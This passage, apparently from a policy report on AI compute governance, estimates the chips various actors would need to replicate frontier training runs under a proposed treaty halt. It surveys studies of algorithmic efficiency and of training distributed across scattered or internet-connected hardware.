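The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 50. Under the same assumptions, a run of Grok 4's size would need between 26,000 and 1.3 million chips, or 0.13% to 6.4% of the 20 million installed. Even the higher number would leave most of the stock unused, but very few actors could assemble that many chips, while many more could assemble 26,000.

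Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. A project using whatever hardware it could get would probably be at the lower end of that range or below it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, uses chips even less efficiently. The model has to generate its own attempts, which is inference work and leaves the chips' arithmetic units idle much of the time. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If half of a run's FLOP came from reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest from ordinary training at 40%, the run would need 2.5 times as many chips as the first table shows, or about 400,000 for a run of Grok 4's size.

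The number format matters less. Chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, but with less precision. Denain and Wu put the H800's 8-bit speed at about 1.5 times its 16-bit speed. Only one of the models they studied, MiniMax-M2, was trained with 8-bit numbers.

The length of a training run is the easiest thing for an actor to change. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in frontier training runs since 2018 to developers letting them run longer. Developers still avoid runs that last years, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods and finish with a better model. Under a ban on new chips, methods would still improve but hardware would not, so an actor with a few hundred chips would have less to lose by running them for a year. An estimate that assumes the usual 90 days may therefore overstate how many chips a patient actor needs.

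### One run and a whole research programme

The calculations so far cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers also use compute to test ideas in smaller runs, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. An actor with only enough compute for the final run would have to get all the important choices right the first time.

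Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research spending on compute went to final runs:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The size of their final training runs had to be estimated, and the estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to about 12%.

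The paper warns that these are shares of spending, which differ from shares of FLOP because chips do less arithmetic per hour during experiments. Spending is the better measure for counting chips, since a chip that sits half idle during an experiment is still unavailable for anything else. On these figures, a whole research programme takes roughly 4 to 10 times as much chip time as its final runs. A programme built around a run of GPT-4's size would need about 7,000 to 17,000 H100s for a year, and one built around a run of Grok 4's size would need about 175,000 to 410,000.

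This multiplier is rough, because a company's yearly research budget covers several models, including future ones, and some research unrelated to the next release. But it makes a large difference to small actors. An organisation with 1,100 H100s could complete DeepSeek-V3's final run in three months, but the programme behind a run of that size might occupy the same chips for one to two and a half years.

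The multiplier makes little difference when compared with the world's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. At $1.50 to $3.00 per H100 per hour, that would rent 160,000 to 310,000 H100s for the whole year, or at most 1.6% of the chips sold by the end of 2025. The existing stock could support many research programmes of that size, provided somebody controlled enough of it.

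### Whether a follower can skip the research

The multiplier comes from companies that were competing to develop new models. A determined actor may be content to copy an existing model, which takes less compute. Denain and Wu point out that a company some way behind the leaders should be able to learn from them what works and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's figures fit this prediction but Z.ai's do not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

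Other evidence suggests that imitation can be quick. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months. DeepSeek trained its own reasoning model, R1, with perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, though the estimate for o1 is speculative.

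A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice usually called distillation. Epoch AI estimates from patchy evidence that this can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, and by more if the follower only wants a narrow skill. But much smaller models lose some of their teacher's abilities, and strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still requires the follower to do its own reinforcement learning.

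Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully make up the difference. The leaders also copy from their smaller rivals, run more experiments, and train their next model while a follower is reproducing the last one. This is good evidence about commercial competition, but it applies only partly to a determined actor, who may not need to keep up with anybody. If some fixed level of capability is dangerous, the actor only has to reach it once, even years after the leaders did. Under a treaty that stopped frontier training, the leaders would not be moving ahead.

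### Staff, power and connected clusters

An actor with enough chips still needs people who know how to use them. Leading American companies pay early-career researchers about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays, according to Epoch AI. Such salaries are a small obstacle for a state or a large company. Secrecy is probably a bigger one, because an illegal project has to recruit from a fairly small pool of specialists and trust all of them to keep quiet.

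The chips also need electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that they held 386,000 H100e, or about 1.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 320 chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP would draw about half a megawatt. The 6,800 chips for a run of GPT-4's size would draw about 10 megawatts, as much as about 8,000 American homes. The 160,000 chips for Grok 4 would draw about 250 megawatts, which very few existing sites could supply.

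Assembling a cluster also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips almost immediately, that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and that building a new data centre for hundreds of thousands typically takes one to two years. A determined and well-funded company can move considerably faster: xAI built Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. But Epoch's estimates assume that chips are for sale. If new sales stopped, an actor with no chips would have to collect used ones from many owners and then install and connect them, unless it could train across separate sites.

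An actor that takes over a working data centre avoids nearly all of these problems. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete the equivalent of one GPT-4 training run every day and a half using 16-bit numbers. He expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

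Most chips are already in use. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the time and thought a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. He said that tying up that much of the fleet for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", because the company needs its chips to serve customers and run experiments. That gives a business reason to hold back, but it would not stop a government that had decided to commandeer the hardware, since the disruption would fall on the company's customers.

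### Which actors have enough

The formula can also give the largest training run that an actor's chips allow. The table below uses the first set of assumptions (16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and 90 days). The last column shows the largest run if only a tenth of the chips are free for the final run, which is close to OpenAI's share in 2024.

| Actor | H100e | Largest run, all chips (FLOP) | Largest run, a tenth of them (FLOP) |
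|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of 300 H100s | 300 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^22 |
| Company with MiniMax's research budget | 5,000–11,000 | 2–3 × 10^25 | 2–3 × 10^24 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| China, end of 2025, with smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 6 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^26 |
| United States, end of 2025 | 14 million | 4 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^27 |

An order of 300 H100s, which is ordinary in China's grey market, would cost a criminal or ideological group a little over $9 million. The group could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP by running them for just over three months, if it had the staff and made no serious mistakes. Matching the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 would take the same chips most of a year, and matching GPT-4's would take more than five years. The third premise of the scale argument is therefore false for such a group, unless better methods greatly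 reduce the compute it needs.

A company with a research budget like MiniMax's can afford a considerably larger training run. For $141 million it could rent between 5,000 and 11,000 H100s for a year, and a run of GPT-4's size would use 15 to 31% of that chip time. MiniMax spent about that share on final runs, so a programme on this scale is realistic for a modest commercial developer. GPT-4 was the most capable model in the world in early 2023, and the compute for a run of its size is now within the budget of developers well below the frontier.

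China could repeat Grok 4's training run with about 9% of its chips. If the research programme took ten times as much chip time as the final run, it would occupy nearly a quarter of them for a year. This assumes that the government pooled chips now held by many companies, including Huawei-made and smuggled ones, and that enough of them were in large connected clusters. A powerful government could probably arrange this, but it would have to take the chips away from the companies using them. China's margin depends on having time. At 15% utilisation and with only 30 days to finish, the Grok 4 run would need over 70% of the country's chips.

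The United States has enough chips to repeat any run in the table. The leading American developers are in a similar position, since a company that trained a frontier model last year still has most of the chips it used and has usually added many more.

It is harder to estimate how large a training run smaller states could carry out, because nobody has a reliable count of the chips in most of them. A state with one large foreign-owned data centre on its territory might be able to seize enough chips for a run of GPT-4's size. Far fewer states could find 160,000 chips in one place.

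These calculations don't show that any of these actors could match the best models of late 2026. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train such models, and outside estimates are weak even for older ones. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as speculative. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rests on little more than Anthropic's hint that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, as one press report suggests, the final training run would need about 320,000 H100s for 90 days, or 18% of China's chips at the end of 2025.

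The research behind such models has also become much more expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers serving customers as well as research, but it is about 70 times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. An actor outside the largest states and companies would have to find a much cheaper way to reach the same capabilities.

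## Studies of efficiency: how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, a fixed stock of chips can train stronger models over time. Published estimates say the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 to about 60 each year. At a factor of 3, a result that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP last year takes 10^24 this year.

Compounded over five years, the lowest of these rates cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 240 and the highest by nearly 800 million. At the highest rate, a single H100 could then do in about five minutes what takes 10^26 FLOP today. That is hard to believe, so the fastest estimates probably apply to a short period or a special kind of progress.

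### Three estimates

The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted text from two standard collections. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

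error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become, and A, B, α and β are constants. To measure progress, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a later model is treated as larger and trained on more data than an earlier one with the same N and D. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a 3-fold fall each year. The study covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text, not the refinement that follows.

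Single benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) soon become too easy to measure progress over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, C. They assumed that C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. The researchers estimated k from twelve of Meta's Llama models, because models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

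That number depends heavily on k. The estimates are 5 and 4 times a year from the first two Llama generations but 20 from Llama 3.1, and the whole range runs from 1 to 50. In the same study, leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year on the combined scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If a fixed stock of chips kept training compute constant, better methods alone might still add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). At that rate, models would improve by the equivalent of that gap about every two years.

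The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each capability level, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. At the median level, the compute needed fell 16-fold per year. An average weighted by his own judgement of the data at each level gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His overall estimate is about 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

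### Progress at the frontier and imitation

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve, at a given amount of compute, because of better methods. Catch-up progress, which Scher measured, is how quickly the compute needed to match a result falls once someone has achieved it. Catch-up can be much faster because a follower knows the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and can train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case in which a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the original's training compute.

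The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original model, without which the copy could not exist. The rates of 16 and 60 therefore apply to an actor who wants to match an existing model, and can't be used to estimate how soon a small actor could build something entirely new.

Scher's method also tends to overstate the speed. At each capability level it selects the model with the lowest estimated compute, so an underestimate for one model can set the trend. The results range from 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold a year for the median and 44-fold for the weighted average, and the critic withdrew the point.

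The same critic also made stronger objections. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models "reason" at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Scher's own example shows the second effect. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about one-eleventh of the training compute, but it produced about seven times as much text on the index's tests. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, since running a model on a single task usually costs little compared with what a malicious group can spend. That seems right for an attack that needs a few successful answers, but less so for a project that needs many copies of a model working for months.

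### What later studies add

Several analyses from 2026 support the view that the compute needed for a given capability falls at least a few-fold a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effect of compute from that of methods shared across the industry and that of each developer's own techniques. Shared progress alone cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites similar evidence that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with open-weight models fell about 3-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed at about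 4-fold a year in 2025, according to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Epoch AI's review is more sceptical of all the numbers, although its author, Anson Ho, also led the studies that found 3 and 6. He accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 study wrongly treats all developers as equally skilled at any given time, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Updated data also widen that study's interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. But Ho thinks most estimates leave out much of the progress in refining models after pre-training, which would make them too low. His best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

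Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency matters much more behind the frontier than at it, which may be their most useful finding for a regulator. They attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period studied, or close to 8,000-fold if small developers are included. They note that such savings also lower the cost for malicious actors, though not necessarily for the most advanced systems.

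The 80 to 90% figure is probably too high, because the study's choice of first and last models exaggerates how much compute grew and therefore how much it explains. The comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, which took far less compute than the stronger GPT-4, released a few months earlier. It ends with GPT-4.5, for which the researchers use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which improved a great deal through refinement after pre-training. Its finding about modest capabilities does not depend on GPT-4.5 and seems more reliable.

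### Whether small training runs benefit

Most of these studies assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models, removing recent innovations one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same error. Most innovations had each saved less than half the compute. Even with estimates from other papers for methods they did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 baseline implies for 2012 to 2023.

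Much of the gap seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, which began around 2017. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one piece at a time, while nearly all current language models are based on the Transformer. The Transformer used compute about 8 times as efficiently as LSTMs at an easy target and 29 times as efficiently at a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating this to the larger runs of 2023, and including the gain from a better balance between model size and data, gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large compute budgets have gained much more from new methods than those with small budgets.

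If so, a small actor would gain less from future methods than the average rates suggest. But the evidence is thin. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI's review points out that extending the trend to modern runs means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Even the large runs for which Gundlach and colleagues calculate big gains took only about 10^22 FLOP, which a few H100s can now complete in three months. Almost anybody with a rack of AI chips can therefore already get the gains they attribute to scale. Their result helps a regulator only if the next important methods work best at 10^25 FLOP or more.

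Better data may also be a more important source of progress than better algorithms, and it might benefit small and large runs more equally. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer model designs with those from newer datasets between 2019 and 2025. The gains from data were much larger, although they warn against concluding that work on the models mattered little. Ho also thinks data explains much of the recent gain, partly because capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little.

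A limit on compute could change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers who keep adding compute, so capabilities would stop improving soon after training runs stopped growing. But it adds that people facing a long-term limit might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Past progress happened while compute was growing fast, so it is a poor guide to what researchers would find if they could no longer add compute.

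### Sixteen chips for a year

Suppose a group has sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's proposed treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the group has about one five-hundredth of the compute used in a run of that size. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a year's work on the sixteen chips will match that run after log(500)/log(r) years. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller and a larger target.

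| Compute the result takes today | 3 times a year | 6 times | 16 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.8 years | 4.8 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |

These are the waits before the group can start its run, which then takes another year.

The waits are too short because they assume that the group spends all its chip time on one final run and makes no serious mistakes. If it needs nine-tenths of that time for experiments, as OpenAI apparently did in 2024, the wait grows by about two years when the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and by seven months when it falls 60-fold. The waits also assume that the group matches the most efficient developers in the world. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently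 as others, partly through techniques they keep to themselves. And a model that equals a larger one on benchmarks may still do worse on long or unfamiliar tasks, which building a weapon would probably involve.

Other assumptions make the estimated waits too long. The group could use more than sixteen chips or train for more than a year. With 160 chips, the wait falls from 5.7 years to 3.6 if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year. The group could also start from an open-weight model and use its compute only to refine it. If the dangerous ability is narrow, it may need much less than 10^26 FLOP. AI systems that do AI research could also speed up the search for better methods.

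The fastest rates are also the least likely to last, since they come from about two years in which developers adopted reasoning and distillation. A wait of about three to six years therefore seems more plausible for a capable group aiming at 10^26 FLOP than a year and a half, though the evidence can't rule out the shorter wait.

One of Scher's forecasts comes close to testing this example. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly what the sixteen chips can do in a year. His critic disagreed with the method but predicted a similar figure, 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That year has passed, but nobody seems to have published a check of either forecast.

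### Whether the leaders' head start protects anyone

Efficiency also helps the actors who have the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which gives every actor a better model for the same investment. The largest investor therefore reaches a new capability first, and by the time a smaller one reaches it, the leader has a stronger model. If the capability is dangerous, the leader will usually discover it first and can warn others or prepare defences.

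The table of waits also gives a rough idea of how long that warning might be. A company that reaches a dangerous capability with 10^26 FLOP today would have between 1.5 and 5.7 years before a group with sixteen chips could begin to match it. In that time, software companies could use the stronger model to find and fix security flaws, and governments could tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders or stockpile treatments. This assumes that the company notices the danger, tells somebody, and doesn't publish the model.

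The argument is weaker when the harm depends only on an absolute level of capability, because the leader's head start then delays the danger without removing it. A model that can help design a pathogen remains just as useful for that purpose after a better model appears elsewhere. The leader's advantage helps only if it produces a defence that works and reaches people in time. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in days, but vaccinating a population takes much longer, and some attacks may have no good defence.

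A halt to frontier training would also shorten the warning time for any capability discovered later. If every law-abiding developer had to stay below 10^24 FLOP, the leaders could train with only five times as much compute as the sixteen-chip group. At the same rates, their training lead would be five months to a year and a half, instead of years. New capabilities would arrive more slowly, though, and companies would keep the stronger models they already had and far more chips to run them on.

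### Fixed thresholds and limits on research

A fixed compute threshold permits stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at the limit in their proposed treaty will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time such an agreement begins. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will after three years achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. If it falls by a factor of 6, the same run will achieve what takes about 2 × 10^26, roughly ten times what GPT-4 took. Reporting rules such as the EU's weaken in the same way, though less noticeably, since a developer can train increasingly capable models while staying under the threshold.

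Regulators could lower the treaty's threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, which is Ho's best guess, the threshold would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in two years to stay equally strict. About three H100s can complete such a run in 90 days, so the rule would soon cover ordinary university research, and inspectors would have to look for clusters that fit in a cupboard. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute is probably no longer feasible.

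The alternative is to slow the research that makes training cheaper. The treaty would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify, and governments would check compliance through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months, because researchers could otherwise keep finding new methods that weaken the regime's compute thresholds. He considers such progress almost impossible to reverse. He also argues that few people can advance the frontier today, so a secret state programme would have trouble hiring them unnoticed.

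One objection to restricting this research is that a ban would be hard to enforce. Researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state that will not show inspectors its military data centres is unlikely to show them its classified research. Barnett concedes both points, and adds that controls on human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Deciding which work to forbid is also hard. If better data drives much of the progress, a ban might have to cover filtering web pages and writing practice problems, which thousands of people do for harmless products. A broad ban would give up useful applications and might obstruct work on making AI safer, while a narrow one would miss some of the work that reduces the compute needed for training. Neither would affect methods that are already public, which may be enough for an actor who only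 wants to copy an existing model.

If the largest efficiency gains need large runs, a limit on compute would itself slow further gains. Gundlach and colleagues expect that restrictions on compute could substantially slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it at scale. This weakens the case for restricting research during a short pause. A government that wants a pause of a year or two could set the compute threshold low at the start and accept that better methods will make it somewhat less effective over time.

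Doing without such restrictions is much harder in a halt that lasts decades, which is what MIRI has in mind. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then have to fall to what one H100 can perform in twelve hours to stay as strict as it was at the start.

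## Training demonstrations on scattered and consumer hardware

The estimate that China could repeat Grok 4's training run with about 9% of its chips assumed that those chips were in large connected clusters. Many of the world's chips are outside such clusters, and they increase what an actor can train only if chips in separate buildings can work together. Public demonstrations show that they can, with some loss, but the largest known training run over the internet used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

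### Why distance is an obstacle

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, the groups exchange and average the changes they have calculated, so that the copies stay identical. In a data centre, a step can take less than a second. Internet connections are roughly a thousand times slower than the links between chips in a data centre, so chips training this way over the internet would spend nearly all their time waiting for each other's data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

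Low-communication training avoids most of the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their results and continue from the merged version. Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. It cut communication by a factor of up to 500 with only a small loss in quality. Sites can also compress what they send.

The copies of the model drift apart between merges, which wastes some of the work. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight hurt the result as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about 6, though nobody has tried anywhere near that many sites.

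Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because separate chips can generate attempts at a task without exchanging anything until an attempt is finished.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two situations that people often confuse in policy debates. In one, a single organisation trains across several sites it controls. In the other, independent owners pool their chips over the internet with nobody in overall charge. Both use the same algorithms, but a state or large company with its own sites doesn't have to persuade strangers to help or check whether they are cheating.

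### One owner with several sites

The best evidence on a single owner training across scattered sites comes from Google DeepMind. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have over those distances. Each site keeps training while a central program merges whatever results have arrived, whereas in the original DiLoCo every site had to wait for the slowest one before merging.

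*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. At each size, the two methods produced models with about the same test scores. Training one model on two generations of Google's chips at once also had little effect on its scores, which is relevant because the installed base contains chips of many ages and speeds.

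These models were small, however. The 9-billion-parameter run took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, and some of the results on hardware failure come from simulation. In a simulated system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the new method kept the hardware doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips.

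Companies already train commercial models across a few large data centres. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a company that splits a 10-gigawatt training run among several giant data centres because no single place can supply enough electricity. Such a company would own the sites and could lay dedicated cables between them. The study shows how the largest developers might keep growing, but it provides very little evidence about training across small sites on ordinary connections.

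An actor that controls a handful of substantial data centres could therefore combine most of their computing power for one training run. If splitting a run across eight sites loses as much efficiency as the older experiments suggest, China would need about 240,000 H100e instead of 160,000 to repeat Grok 4's run in 90 days, or 13% of its stock instead of 9%. If Google DeepMind's results hold at that scale, the loss would be smaller. Both estimates are extrapolations, because nobody has published a comparison near frontier size. These methods also require each site to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out the smallest sites.

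### Independent owners on the internet

Several start-ups have trained models on chips that belong to many different people. The table lists the main runs. The third column gives the total FLOP for each run, calculated at about six FLOP per parameter per token (a short piece of text) of training data.

| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved participants at once |
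| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware, about 17 at a time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | The developer, renting in five US data centres |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with gaming cards |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these demonstrations by total compute. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that at least 70 participants contributed to the run and that their chips were computing about 94% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size from the company Prime Intellect, was 82%. Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 33%, and Consilience, from Nous Research, scored 24%.

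Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained centrally, scored 66% on the same test with nearly twice Covenant-72B's compute. Scattered training may still lose some performance. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B had newer and probably better training data, so a centralized run on the same data might have done better still. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B beat K2, a similar centrally trained model, on hard mathematics problems but fell well behind it on school-level ones and on a broad set of reasoning tasks. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged Covenant-72B standard for 2023 or 2024 and a little old-fashioned for 2026.

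Prime Intellect's later models are mixed evidence for training on scattered hardware. The company made INTELLECT-2 by training an existing 32-billion-parameter model further with reinforcement learning, using attempts at tasks generated on more than 800 machines. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model, though the cause may be unrelated to the scattered hardware. The company went back to a central cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3.

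No run larger than Covenant-72B seems to have followed. Orion-100B has more parameters, but according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, it was a test that the company Macrocosmos stopped after about two days because of cost, having used roughly a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. It ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the network that produced Covenant-72B planned a trillion-parameter model after the original team left. The model it has since released has 10 billion parameters, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*.

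### How far internet training could grow

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI does not expect frontier training over the internet to happen before 2030. It is fairly optimistic about the technical side, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing communication. The main limit is how many chips such a project can attract. Companies that can afford frontier training have little reason to do it this way, since their own data centres are more efficient.

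Epoch AI used two older projects to estimate how large a training run on scattered hardware could be. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as GPT-4's training took. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

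Both comparisons seem to overstate what a training network could do without new chips. Folding@home's protein simulations split into independent jobs, unlike ordinary training, and Kryś and colleagues warn against converting the project's speed directly into AI training. Bitcoin's network grew because its members could keep buying machines. If chip sales stopped, a training network could grow only by taking existing chips from other uses.

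Some of Epoch AI's figures also need correcting. It put the speed of the network training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 1/300 of the speed of a leading data centre. At that speed the run would have taken six days, but the timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply nearly three months, so the network was probably more than ten times slower than Epoch AI thought. Runs that grow 20-fold a year would also become 5,000 times larger, Epoch AI's upper limit, in less than three years, whereas Epoch AI says that today's growth could last three to six years before reaching the limits it describes.

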